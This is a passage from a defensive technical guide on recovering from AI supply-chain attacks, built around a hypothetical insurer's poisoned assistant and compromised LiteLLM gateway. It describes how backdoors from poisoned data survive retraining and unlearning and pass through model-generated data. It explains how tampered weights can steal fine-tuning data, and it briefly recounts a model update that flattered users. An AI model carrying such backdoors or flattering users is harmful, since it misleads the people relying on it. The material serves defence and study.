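Training the poisoned model further on clean examples would be the easiest remedy, but it did not remove the backdoor in tests by Boisvert and colleagues. They used up to 5,000 clean examples for the customer service model, and the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent. For the website agent, they used a cleaned version of its original training data, and the rate stayed at 100 per cent. Performance on ordinary tasks improved at first, so the developer would have seen signs of progress while the backdoor remained.

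These models were first trained on much more poisoned data than an attacker would probably get into the insurer's corpus: half the customer service examples and a quarter of the website examples. The researchers also tested a lighter dose, which might be easier to train away. They took a customer service model trained on data that was only 5 per cent poisoned and gave it reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. After three passes through 200 clean tasks, its success on ordinary tasks had risen from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack success rate had gone from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the behaviour it set off was never penalised.

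OpenAI found, more encouragingly, that training a misaligned model on correct information pushed it back towards helpful behaviour. However, that model misbehaved on ordinary questions, where the effect of the correction was easy to see. Clarke and colleagues describe research by Dubiński and others in which further training on harmless data removed misbehaviour from ordinary prompts but left it on prompts that resembled the original training data. Further training is thus a reasonable repair when the data was merely wrong, but when the data was poisoned, it may remove the visible misbehaviour and leave the backdoor.

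### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning methods alter a trained model to make it resemble one that never saw certain records. One simple version trains the model on those records but reverses the direction of each update. These methods take far less computation than retraining, and privacy law has created demand for them because people can ask a company to delete their data.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models trained on poisoned data. The methods failed to remove several kinds of poison, even with a generous computing budget.

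The methods also require the operator to identify which records to forget. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) examined cases where the operator has found only some of the bad data. Most methods, even retraining from scratch without the known bad records, worked only if the operator had identified most of it. Retraining removes the influence of every record the operator leaves out, but the new model is still trained on the bad records nobody found.

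If the engineer is pressed to use unlearning anyway, she can at least test it on the kettle claims. A good result would be weak evidence that the poisoning is gone, because the method may have suppressed the response to the exact phrase tested but not to "a green kettle with an enamel finish".

### Retraining one shard

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which makes it possible to remove data by repeating only part of the training. The operator divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models answer each request together, for instance by voting. Within each shard, training proceeds in slices, and the program saves a checkpoint before each one. To remove a record, the operator returns to the checkpoint before its slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

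Suppose the insurer had split its corpus into ten shards of 400 examples. Retraining everything takes 48 processor-hours, or $96, and retraining one shard takes about 4.8 hours, or just under $10. If the contractor's 1,200 examples fill three shards, retraining those three costs about $29. But if the insurer had shuffled the examples before dividing them, 100 poisoned records would almost certainly have reached all ten shards, and the method would save nothing. Sharding helps against poison only if the data is divided by source. Dividing it that way also limits the damage before any retraining, because the three models trained on the contractor's examples can't outvote the other seven.

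A saving of $67 doesn't justify making the insurer run ten models for every request. Each model would also have learned from only 400 examples, and ten paragraphs of advice are harder to combine by vote than ten labels. The method makes more sense for a fraud classifier that sorts claims into two classes and costs millions to train. If a full run costs $5 million, retraining three shards out of ten saves $3.5 million.

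### When full retraining is enough

Full retraining means going back to a checkpoint from before the poison and repeating the fine-tuning on a corrected corpus. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise advises retraining from trusted baselines. The argument that this removes the backdoor has five premises:

1. The starting checkpoint is sound.
2. The new corpus contains no poisoned records, or too few to have an effect.
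3. The training script, its settings and the chat template are free of the attacker's changes.
4. The new corpus contains nothing that the poisoned model wrote.
5. The attacker cannot change any of these before training ends.
6. Therefore the new model does not have the backdoor.

The first premise can easily be false if a company builds each new model on the last one. Suppose the contractor delivered poisoned records in June and the insurer fine-tuned in July and again in September, each time starting from its latest model. Going back to the July model would restore the backdoor, so the engineer has to start from the downloaded base model, after checking that its digest matches the developer's.

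The second premise is the hardest to establish. Boisvert and colleagues calculated how many poisoned examples would remain after a developer screened a corpus containing 200 of them, all about customer service. An AI model had produced these examples after reading planted instructions, which made them a little easier to detect. The most sensitive screener caught 20.8 per cent, leaving 158, and 100 had been enough for a backdoor in the earlier test. The insurer should therefore choose records by their source rather than rely on finding the bad ones. It can leave out all 1,200 of the contractor's examples and take its staff's 2,800 from a copy made before the notebook server ran the malicious gateway. This discards many good answers, which staff will have to write again.

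The fourth premise is easy to overlook when choosing data to fill the gap. Even the assistant's better answers from the log database might carry the poisoned behaviour into the new model, including answers that never mention kettles. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model instructed to answer in German wrote only lists of numbers. Other copies of the same base model, trained on a mixture of these lists and ordinary ones, began to answer in German when the trigger appeared. The lists contained no German, so reading them would not have revealed anything. The insurer should therefore exclude everything the assistant wrote after its first poisoned training run, unless the new base model is of a different kind. Research has generally found that this effect occurs only when the two models share a starting point.

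For the third and fifth premises, the engineer takes the script and settings from a trusted copy and trains on a freshly built machine that the notebook server cannot reach. After the run, she asks the new model in many ways about claims involving green enamel kettles. This test is more useful than the earlier search for an unknown backdoor, because she knows one trigger that worked on the old model. It can't rule out a second trigger that nobody has reported, so the insurer still depends on having left out the records that might have taught the model that trigger.

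## Rolling back to a version that can be trusted

Once the insurer has isolated the bad component, it needs a sound version to run instead. The version running just before the alarm may also be compromised, because the attack may have begun long before anyone noticed it.

A known-good version is an earlier version with positive evidence that it is sound. A digest recorded before the attacker could have got in is evidence of this kind, and so is a comparison with clean source code. Months of trouble-free use are much weaker evidence, because a backdoored model can also run for months without trouble.

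### When the latest backup is bad too

Suppose the insurer copies its production system every six hours, starting at midnight. On the night of the malicious gateway release, the attacker's code first ran at 01:35, and the engineer read the advisory at 13:40. The two newest copies, from 06:00 and noon, contain the malicious gateway. If she restored either one after the security lead had issued new passwords, the attacker would get the new passwords too. She has to go back to the midnight copy. The weights and the corpus must also date from before 01:35, since the attacker may have been able to change them.

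Poisoned data can make every backup useless. Suppose again that the contractor delivered poisoned records in June and the insurer fine-tuned on them in July and September. A claims handler reports the green enamel kettle on 20 October. If the insurer keeps nightly backups for 30 days, all 30 contain a poisoned model. To recover, it needs the original base model and the corpus as it stood in May, which an ordinary backup schedule would have deleted. The insurer should archive the base model and the corpus behind every model it deploys. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so this costs little.

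Dates also matter in LiteLLM's October compromise. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker had owner-level access to the project's repositories from 10 October, 11 days before the malicious release. LiteLLM said on 21 October that all previous versions were safe, but its maintainers still had a different explanation of the break-in at that time. Version 1.106.2, which Wiz recommended, may well be safe, but a cautious user would compare its files with the source code or choose a release from before 10 October.

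### How LiteLLM audited its releases

After the March compromise, LiteLLM said it had audited every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. The maintainers downloaded each published file, computed its SHA-256 digest, searched the file for known traces of the malware, and compared its contents with the matching commit, a saved state of the source code. All 20 packages and 20 container images on the published list passed. LiteLLM also said that the security firm Veria Labs had independently reviewed the last 20 versions.

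The list is narrower than the announcement. It includes container images back to 1.78.0 but PyPI packages only back to 1.81.3, so someone who installed version 1.80 from PyPI would find no digest to check it against. It also gives different commits for the package and the image numbered 1.81.15. An instruction to "go back to 1.81.15" is therefore ambiguous, so a runbook should record the digest as well as the version number.

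The digest only identifies the file that the maintainers examined, so the case that the file is sound rests on the other two checks.

The search for known traces can find only malware that somebody has already described. For example, a search for March's startup file would have missed October's, which had different names.

Comparison with the source code is the strongest of the three checks because it can reveal an added file that nobody has seen before. It misses malicious code in the source itself, so LiteLLM separately confirmed that nobody had pushed any to the main branch. It also misses a malicious dependency, since the source code normally lists dependencies but doesn't include their contents. In a container image, many files come from the base image and have no counterpart in LiteLLM's repository to compare them with.

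Even comparing a package can go wrong if its archive unpacks differently in different programs. The investigator's tool might show a clean file while the installer writes a malicious one. PyPI (2025) began rejecting several kinds of ambiguous archive at upload, but this doesn't check files uploaded earlier. An investigator can avoid the problem by using the production installer to install the package on an isolated machine, then comparing the installed files.

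None of the three checks looks for ordinary programming mistakes.

### Whether an older release is safer

In March LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once the maintainers had verified it. In an advisory, GitLab also told users to downgrade and named 1.82.6 as the last known clean release. On 20 April, 27 days after the attack, LiteLLM disclosed a serious flaw in its gateway, CVE-2026-42208, which it says affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 8 of the 20 audited packages, among them 1.82.6. It also includes 1.83.0, the clean release the maintainers published on 30 March from their rebuilt pipeline.

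The flaw is an SQL injection, which lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. The gateway looks up each caller's key in its database, and the affected versions inserted whatever the caller sent directly into the query. A caller could send a quotation mark followed by their own query, and the database would run it before the gateway had decided whether to let them in. The database holds the keys issued to users, the model providers' keys and the gateway's own settings. Weeks earlier, LiteLLM had said that in its investigation so far it had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in.

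*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) dates the first attack observed by the security company Sysdig to 04:24 UTC on 26 April, 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory reached GitHub's global database, which feeds many automatic alerts. LiteLLM had posted the advisory on its own page more than three and a half days before it reached that database. An operator who watched LiteLLM's page therefore had over five days to upgrade, while one who waited for an automatic alert had a day and a half. The attacker immediately targeted the three tables with the most valuable secrets, but Sysdig saw no sign that anyone used stolen keys afterwards.

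Rolling back further, to version 1.81.15, avoids the SQL injection but not the command-running flaw described earlier, CVE-2026-42271. Every release that the audit cleared has that flaw. LiteLLM fixed it only in 1.83.7, according to GitLab.

| LiteLLM release | Malware | SQL injection | Command flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81.15 | None found in the audit | No | Yes |
| 1.82.6 | None found in the audit | Yes | Yes |
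| 1.82.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.83.0 | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| 1.83.7 | None reported | Fixed | Fixed |

According to TechRadar, Check Point warns that versions before 1.83.9, including 1.83.7, have two further flaws, one of which could send providers' keys to an attacker. LiteLLM says it had already fixed the other in 1.83.0, so 1.83.9 is probably just the first version with both fixes.

The advice to downgrade was still right in March, because users had to choose between a release that stole their passwords and one with flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. Leaving the pin in place afterwards was dangerous. Version 1.82.6 was a reasonable choice on 27 March but had become a bad one by 20 April, although its files had not changed. A rollback pin therefore needs a review date and a named person who reads the project's advisories. Sometimes no earlier version is acceptable, and the operator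 has to upgrade to a fixed one.

An operator who can't upgrade immediately can reduce the risk for a few days. Clark suggests putting a filter in front of the gateway to reject keys containing quotation marks or database commands. For the command flaw, users can block the two test addresses the attack uses, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

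### Getting the old release back unchanged

A release on PyPI can contain several files, such as one for each operating system. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to a release that was years old. Some users' installers would then have chosen the new file, even if those users had pinned the version number. Pinning the digest would have prevented this.

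PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced that the index now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, which closes most of this gap. PyPI's staff knew of no attack that had used the method. They had hesitated to add the rule because some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python, but they found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so for Python 3.14 after more than 14 days.

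PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because they have no formal way to check whether a release is closed. The 14-day limit also helps least with rollbacks, which often go back to a release only a few days old.

A new option in the installer pip makes it consider only packages uploaded before a chosen date (ichard26, 2026, *What's new in pip 26.0*). The insurer could also use this option to return all its gateway's dependencies to their state on one day. It should choose a day before the attacker first got in, and still check the result for known flaws.

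The old release may not be available. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the whole LiteLLM project during the March incident, so nobody could download any version. An operator needs its own copy of each approved version, with its digest stored elsewhere. The insurer's package mirror isn't enough, because it automatically collected the malicious release along with the good ones.

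### Parts that have to move together

Responders have to roll back the weights, tokenizer and chat template together, because restoring one without the others can break the system. A tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, and the weights work only with the numbering they were trained on. With the wrong tokenizer, the number for "pipe" might be the one the model learned as "roof". The chat template should be the one used in fine-tuning.

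An adapter contains corrections to one set of base weights. It may load onto another set of the same shape without an error but make the answers worse. Prompts need checking too, because engineers often write them to correct behavior specific to one model.

A retrieval index lets an assistant search documents by meaning. To build it, a model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the document's meaning. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so a search that mixes them returns the wrong documents, often without reporting an error. An operator that changes the embedding model therefore has to rebuild the index.

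Inference libraries also depend on each other. In February 2026, a small change to LiteLLM made it send a setting that vLLM did not accept, and every request for embeddings from vLLM failed for about three hours, according to LiteLLM. Testing with another provider would have missed the problem because the others worked normally. Restoring an old list of dependencies could also bring back vulnerable libraries underneath the gateway, such as the version of Starlette that let attackers exploit the command flaw without a login.

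Changing credentials can cause similar trouble. LiteLLM describes conversations containing encrypted items that worked only with the provider account that created them. When the gateway sent the next message with a key from another account, the request failed. If a rotation moves the insurer to a new provider account, staff may have to start new conversations.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier model leaves in place everything people made with the compromised one. These derived artefacts include compressed copies, merges (models made by combining its weights with those of others), distilled models (trained on its answers), embeddings and cached answers. AI agents may also keep memories, which are notes they save for later sessions. A note written by an agent running on the compromised model can mislead a sound model that reads it later.

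Suppose the insurer's assistant was fine-tuned on the poisoned corpus, and the insurer has since made six things with it:

| Derived artefact | Made from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy for the second data centre | Fine-tuned model | Delete and compress the new model |
| Merge with a model that writes letters | Fine-tuned model and letter model | Delete and merge again |
| Small model that sorts incoming claims | 20,000 of the assistant's answers | Retrain on answers from the new model |
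| Cache of answers to common questions | Assistant's answers | Empty |
| Summaries of closed claims | Assistant's answers | Write again |
| Embeddings of those summaries | Summaries and a separate embedding model | Compute again |

The engineer can treat these as a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each component to everything made from it. Arrows run from the corpus to the fine-tuned model, from the model to the assistant's answers, from the answers to the summaries, and from the summaries to their embeddings. She starts at the corpus, follows every arrow and marks whatever she reaches, which includes the fine-tuned model and all six artefacts. Replacing only the model would leave six suspect artefacts in use.

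She can use dates to shorten the list. If the letter merge used a version of the assistant from May, before the poisoned records arrived, she can unmark it. The search index also holds embeddings of policy wording. These can stay because they come from the insurer's own documents and the separate embedding model, and no arrow leads to them from the corpus.

She then rebuilds in the direction of the arrows, replacing the summaries before recomputing the embeddings. Otherwise, the index would still lead staff to the old text. The sorting model needs particular care because harmless-looking answers can pass on a hidden behaviour, at least between models with the same starting point.

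Tracing the gateway incident requires a second kind of arrow, from a component to anything it could write to. For twelve hours the gateway could rewrite every answer that passed through it, even though nobody built a model from it. Cached answers and summaries from 02:00 to 14:00 are suspect, and earlier ones are suspect only if the attacker could have edited them in storage. An arrow also runs from the notebook server to the corpus. The engineer froze the next training run in time, so no arrow runs from an altered corpus to the model in service, and she doesn't have to retrain it.

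### How long a rollback takes

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case of rollback. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about four days, most of which OpenAI spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI had no reason to doubt the older version, an advantage that victims of an attack may lack.

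The faults described in LiteLLM's 2026 incident reports varied widely in duration, though the reports mostly concern ordinary faults and the times are measured from when the fault began. In January the maintainers reversed a faulty entry in a price list in about 20 minutes. Three faults in February lasted about three hours each. In July the gateway lost the benefit of prompt caching for six days. With prompt caching, a provider charges less for text it has recently processed. The answers were correct throughout, so the only symptoms were a lower cache hit rate and bills two to three times as high.

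In September, an older LiteLLM release was safer than a newer one. Version 1.100.0 could use up a server's memory when two other systems failed together, but 1.99.1 and earlier versions could not. The maintainers had merged a fix on 3 September but left it out of 1.100.0, which they declared stable two days later. One customer then had outages between 7 and 9 September, until LiteLLM published a corrected version. An operator with an approved copy of 1.99.1 could have checked it for known flaws and gone back to it without waiting for the corrected version.

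The insurer can use the dependency graph to make a rough estimate of recovery time. A clean gateway image might take half an hour to build and two hours to check. Recovering from the poisoned corpus takes much longer. If assembling a sound corpus takes 16 hours of work and training on it takes 6, the assistant could be ready for testing after 22 hours. After that, the model that sorts claims needs 20,000 new answers, which take four hours at 5,000 an hour, and two hours of training, so it would be ready after 28 hours. More staff could assemble the corpus faster, but training can't start until it is ready.

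### Tests for readmission to service

Before the restored system goes back into service, somebody who did not carry out the rollback should check the following.

1. Every file matches an approved digest. The approval has to rest on evidence from before the attacker's first access or from an independent source. This covers the small files as well as the weights.

2. No known flaw is open to people who could exploit it. The checker reads the advisories on the day of readmission, because those from the day of the release will be out of date.

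3. The old credentials fail, and nobody has used the new ones on a machine that ran the bad component.

4. Every marked item in the dependency graph has been rebuilt, deleted or unmarked, with a written reason. Anything still waiting stays disconnected. The insurer could bring back the assistant while its claims-sorting model is still training.

5. The system behaves as expected under production settings. The checker runs a fixed set of old claims through it and compares the decisions, since the wording will vary anyway. If the incident involved a known trigger, the set includes it in many phrasings. The checker also compares memory use, cache hit rates and cost with figures from before the incident.

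6. A small share of real traffic runs without trouble. At 5 per cent, the assistant would handle 250 requests an hour, or 6,000 in a day. If reviewers read all 6,000 answers and find none that are bad, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of bad answers on such traffic is below 0.05 per cent. This tests only for ordinary faults, not for backdoors.

The insurer should also decide in advance when to take the system out of service again. The on-call engineer should be able to do this alone if a file no longer matches its digest, one of the malware's startup files reappears, or the gateway tries to reach an unapproved address. The engineer should also be able to do it if someone successfully uses a revoked credential or the system gives another bad answer involving the kettle. If a new advisory covers the restored version, the insurer should decide quickly how to respond, though a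 filter or a patch may be enough without a shutdown.

A sudden rise in the provider's bill could mean that someone is using a stolen key or that caching has failed, as it did in July. To tell which, the engineer can compare the provider's count of requests with the gateway's. If the provider counted many more, somebody else is probably using the key, and she should revoke it at once. If the counts agree but fewer requests used the cache, a software fault is more likely.

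If the system has to be taken out of service again, claims handlers should go back to looking up policies by hand. Switching to another old version in a hurry would mean running one that nobody has checked.

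## Which requests, answers and data were exposed

After restoring a sound version, the insurer still has to find out what the attacker could read while the compromised one was running, and which of the assistant's answers it can no longer rely on.

The Ollama flaw exposed data but left answers intact, while a poisoned corpus alters answers without exposing data. A malicious gateway can both read and modify whatever passes through it, as the security company SecureLayer7 points out, so the insurer has to investigate which data was exposed and which answers were altered.

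Data is exposed to reading or alteration if the attacker's code, or a working credential held by the attacker, could have read or changed it. Exposure does not prove theft. Help Net Security reports that the October LiteLLM malware contained code to copy stored credentials from the gateway's database, but researchers cautioned that the code shows the attacker's intent and does not prove that it succeeded against any particular victim. Proof of theft usually has to come from the victim's own records.

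### Counting the requests

Suppose the insurer runs its gateway from LiteLLM's official container image, under the tag "main-stable". A routine restart at 12:30 UTC on 21 October downloads and starts the malicious image. The engineer replaces it at 09:00 UTC the next day. By then the gateway has run the attacker's code for 20.5 hours and, at 5,000 requests an hour, has processed 102,500 requests.

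The insurer has to count requests using its own container start and stop times, because a container that has already started keeps running after the registry withdraws its image. The malicious image was on Docker Hub from 11:46 to 14:20. Counting only that period, at 5,000 requests an hour, would give about 12,800 requests, an eighth of the real figure.

Even 102,500 is an estimate, because claims handlers send few requests at night, so the engineer should count the actual records between the two times. According to LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* release notes, one of its log interfaces now returns only the 10,000 most recent rows. A header marks the response as truncated, but someone who missed it would report 10,000 requests, and the mistaken estimate of 12,800 would seem to confirm that count. The engineer should use the newer interface, which returns the rows in pages, and compare the total with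 counts from the inference engine and the outside provider, in case the malicious gateway left some requests out.

### Data on the host and behind the stolen credentials

Besides the 102,500 requests that the gateway processed, the attacker's code could read whatever was stored on the gateway's machine, including the kinds of keys and passwords that intruders took in Microsoft's LiteLLM case. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that the decryption key is on the same machine, so the provider keys count as exposed too. If the gateway connects AI agents to their tools, it also holds the agents' access tokens for other systems.

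A developer's laptop usually holds more data that an attacker can steal. The October malware collected browsing history and shell history, the record of typed commands, which sometimes include passwords. With a memory leak like Ollama's, the investigator has to work out what passed through the server's memory. The Hacker News notes that engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code, and that the tools' output then ends up in that memory. The leak may therefore expose source code that nobody pasted into a question.

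Stolen credentials extend the exposure to other machines. The gateway's database password gives access to the 3.6 million stored pairs of questions and answers. If the security lead revokes it at 11:00 on 22 October, two hours after the engineer replaced the image, the attacker has had 22.5 hours to use it. Another 112,500 pairs entered the database in that time, so the total exposed is about 3.71 million. That total already includes the 102,500 pairs that the malicious gateway processed.

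The investigator has to determine what each credential gives access to and check whether more credentials are stored there. In a few environments, the October attacker used stolen AWS keys to list the victim's roles, users and other access keys.

An owner's belief that a stolen credential no longer works is weak evidence that it doesn't. After the March archive surfaced in August, one of the largest American technology companies told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had changed all its secrets long before. Beaumont checked, and almost all of them still worked, according to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026).

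To find out whether anyone read the stored conversations, the engineer can check the database's query history, as LiteLLM recommended after the SQL injection flaw. A gateway normally writes one record at a time, so a query that reads a whole table stands out. But many databases don't keep a full history unless someone turned it on beforehand.

Network records can put an upper limit on how much data the attacker took. At 4 kilobytes a pair, 3.6 million pairs come to 14.4 gigabytes. Suppose the database accepts connections only from the gateway's servers, and the firewall recorded 50 megabytes leaving those servers for the internet. Those 50 megabytes could hold 12,500 pairs, or perhaps 50,000 if compressed. The measurement has to include traffic to familiar services, since the fake Llama model sent its stolen data to Hugging Face. The limit doesn't hold if the attacker first moved the data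 to another machine inside the company. All 3.6 million pairs are still exposed, but the insurer would have good reason to think most of them were never taken.

### The records an audit needs

7wData's *AI Incident Response*, a practitioner's guide, lists four things investigators need to reconstruct a failure: the digest of the weights, the full prompt as the model received it (including retrieved documents and tool outputs), the response, and the action that followed. For a supply-chain compromise, the log also needs to include the library version and exact times.

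| Record | What an investigator can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Which model answered, even if two versions had the same name |
| Library version and image digest | Whether the request passed through the bad code |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | What the model received, whether a known trigger was in it, and how to replay it |
| Retrieved context | Whether a wrong answer came from a bad document |
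| Answer | What the user was told, for comparison with a replay |
| Tool calls and their results | What an agent did in other systems, and what may need undoing |
| Time in UTC | Whether the request fell inside the exposure window |

The insurer should add the claim number to the log, because nobody can connect an answer to a payment without it. Logging the address each request went to is also useful. One of the flaws Check Point found in LiteLLM let any user of a gateway redirect its requests to their own server, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. A log that records only the model's name would look normal throughout such an attack.

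The insurer's gateway writes the log, so a malicious gateway could record the model's real answer and send the claims handler a different one. Detecting this takes little work if the check is set up in advance. The engine stores a digest of each answer it computes, and the application stores a digest of each answer it displays. If the two differ, the answer was changed on the way. Formatting has to be identical on both sides, or every answer will look altered.

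### The privacy cost of full logs

A log detailed enough for an audit is also valuable to an attacker. If the engineer kept the full text for a year instead of 30 days, one stolen password could expose 43.8 million conversations instead of 3.6 million. Keeping it for a single day would reduce that to 120,000, but the engineer could not then investigate an attack that took a week to discover.

Logs can also contain secrets that nobody meant to keep. On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its gateway could write callers' API keys to its logs in plain text. If a custom guardrail (a check that an operator adds to screen requests or answers) returned the whole request as its result, the gateway logged all of it, including the headers that carry the caller's key. The keys could then appear in the spending logs, which administrators can see, and in traces sent to monitoring systems, where anyone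 with access could read them. LiteLLM gave the duration as unknown, fixed the fault in version 1.82.3 and told users to rotate any key that might have appeared.

Access to the log database may therefore expose more than conversations. If the insurer had such a guardrail, the stolen database password would also give access to the callers' keys, so the security lead would have to add those keys to the list.

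Braintrust, whose software monitors AI applications, had a similar fault. Its LiteLLM integration could record provider credentials. The fixed version records only fields known to be safe. This is safer than removing fields known to be secret, because an operator can give a secret field any name. For the same reason, Braintrust warns that searching old traces for the usual field names can find nothing even when the traces contain credentials.

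A list of safe fields does not protect a secret that appears in the text itself. LiteLLM reports that Claude Code has put a user's GitHub token in the body of a response. An operator who logs full responses will store such tokens.

The insurer can reduce the cost of full logs in several ways:

- The gateway encrypts each record with a public key, and the insurer keeps the matching private key offline. Someone with the database password then gets 3.6 million records they can't read. The requests in transit stay exposed, because the gateway has to read them to do its job. Staff also lose the ability to search the logs casually.
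- The insurer keeps the full text for 30 days but keeps times, digests and claim numbers for a year. If a poisoned model comes to light after four months, the engineer can at least list the claims it handled.
- Staff remove names and account numbers before storing the text. This can spoil a replay, because the removed part may have been the trigger, as in the bank example of Goldwasser and colleagues.

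Storing digests of the questions instead of the text is not safe. Many questions are short and predictable, so a thief could compute digests of likely questions and look for matches. Digests also can't be used for a replay, which needs the original text.

### Replaying the answers

The engineer now turns to the answers. She takes the logged questions and runs them again on isolated machines, through the suspect model and through one she has good reason to trust. With the answer in the log, that gives her three answers to compare:

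- If the logged answer differs from both replays, something probably changed it after the model produced it, as a malicious gateway could.
- If the logged answer and the suspect model agree but the trusted model differs, the cause is probably the suspect model.
- If all three agree on a wrong answer, the cause is probably further upstream, for instance in the prompt or a retrieved document, as 7wData also advises.

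If a claims handler copied the assistant's answer into the claim file, that copy should be used instead of the log, because the malicious gateway could not control what the handler saved there.

Unlike the tests for unknown backdoors, a replay doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. If the attacker used one during the exposure window, replaying all 102,500 logged questions will include it. The replay can't show that the model is safe to use in future, but it can find bad answers that people have already received. It has to reproduce the original date, because some backdoors depend on it. For an agent, the replay should supply the logged tool results instead of calling live tools, or the agent might send all its emails again.

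As in the readmission tests, the engineer compares recommendations (pay, refuse or ask for more information) and ignores differences in phrasing. Even the trusted model's recommendations vary from run to run. Suppose they change in 3 per cent of cases. Two runs on the same 102,500 questions would then disagree on about 3,075, give or take a hundred or so. An attacker who altered 40 answers would not noticeably change that total.

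She therefore reruns each disagreement ten times on each model. If both models had the same chance p of recommending payment, the probability that the suspect model would recommend it all ten times and the trusted model would refuse all ten times would be p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is at most about one in a million. Across 3,075 disagreements, the chance that even one sound answer would produce such a split is below one in 300. The reruns take 61,500 requests, or about twelve hours at the assistant's usual rate.

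A consistent difference still does not prove an attack. If the trusted model is an older version, it may differ because the insurer has since updated the new one to follow a changed policy. The engineer also cannot rerun an answer that a malicious gateway rewrote, because only one copy exists. In both cases, somebody has to read the claim and the policy.

### How many answers to read

Reading every answer would take too long, so reviewers should start with those that could do the most harm if wrong. Suppose the 102,500 answers consist of 2,500 recommendations on claims above $5,000, 20,000 on smaller claims, and 80,000 explanations of policy wording. The insurer can have people read 6,500 of the answers.

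If reviewers read a random fraction f of a group that contains k altered answers, the chance that they miss all of them is about (1 − f)ᵏ. The insurer can use this to set the three samples:

| Group | Answers | Read | If reviewers find nothing, 95 per cent confidence that the number altered is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims above $5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Smaller claims | 20,000 | 3,000 | 18 |
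| Policy wording | 80,000 | 1,000 | about 240 |

A plain random sample of 6,500 from the whole set would be much worse at detecting tampering with the large claims. If the attacker had altered ten of them, the sample would miss all ten about 52 per cent of the time.

If reviewers recognise only four in five altered answers, they would miss one in five on the large claims, and the limit for smaller claims would rise from 18 to about 23. If a second person read the large claims independently, the share missed would fall to about one in 25. At three minutes an answer, reading the 6,500 answers once would take 325 hours, or about a week for eight people.

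### Following a wrong answer to its effects

For each wrong answer, the insurer has to find out what people or programs did with it, using the claim number to find the decision. It should take particular care to reopen wrongly refused claims without waiting for a complaint, because the customer may have accepted the refusal and paid for the repairs. It can usually find an overpayment later, though it may not recover the money.

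Responders should search separately for an agent's actions in the systems where it acted. The agent's log lists the tool calls it made through the gateway, but a malicious gateway could have added calls or removed them from the log. The email server and the claims database keep their own records of what they received. Responders should begin with actions still in progress or still reversible, such as a scheduled payment.

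Wrong answers can also end up in training data for the claims-sorting model or the assistant itself if the insurer chooses fine-tuning examples from answers that staff rated highly. The insurer should keep everything the gateway processed between 12:30 and 09:00 out of training, including answers that reviewers passed, because checking a sample can't show that every answer is sound.

### Fine-tuning data that leaks through a tampered model

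The fine-tuning corpus can be exposed even if no attacker reached the machine that held it. An attacker who tampers with a base model can make it store parts of the data a later user trains it on. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how to do this by changing only the weights.

Their method uses a single unit of the network, which computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the unit's input, which represents a training example, and w and b are weights. The attacker chooses them so that very few examples make h positive. When one does, the training step changes the weights by

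Δw = −η g x and Δb = −η g

where η is the step size and g measures how fast the error rises with h. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x, the training example. An attacker who knows the original weights and obtains the fine-tuned ones can subtract one from the other and recover it.

Later training steps would normally overwrite the stored example. Feng and Tramèr prevented this by making the first capture shut the unit off permanently. This works if the model misclassifies the captured example, and the attacker's changes make the model's prediction almost random. With 50 classes, the prediction is therefore wrong, and the unit shuts off, about 98 per cent of the time.

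Researchers recovered dozens of training examples from image and text models, including nearly perfect sentences. But the victim had to train all of the model's weights on a classification task, and the attacker needed a copy of the trained model. Recovering whole examples through queries alone worked on a simple image model. The insurer's assistant writes free text and its weights stay on its own servers, so this version of the attack would be hard to use against it.

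Another 2024 paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, describes a more modest attack, which aims to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker tampers with the weights before release and later needs only to query the fine-tuned model. An attack on an insurer's model could reveal that a named person had made a claim.

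*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the theft to models that write text. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to follow a secret instruction to repeat a training question that starts with a given word. After a victim fine-tunes the model, the attacker can use the same instruction to extract the victim's questions. In tests with 5,000 examples, the attack recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the questions word for word, and 94.9 per cent when the attacker knew which words the questions started with.

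The attack works when the training program teaches the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which was the default in several popular frameworks. The engineer should check the insurer's training script for this setting. If the script trained the model only on the answers, this particular attack would have been much less effective.

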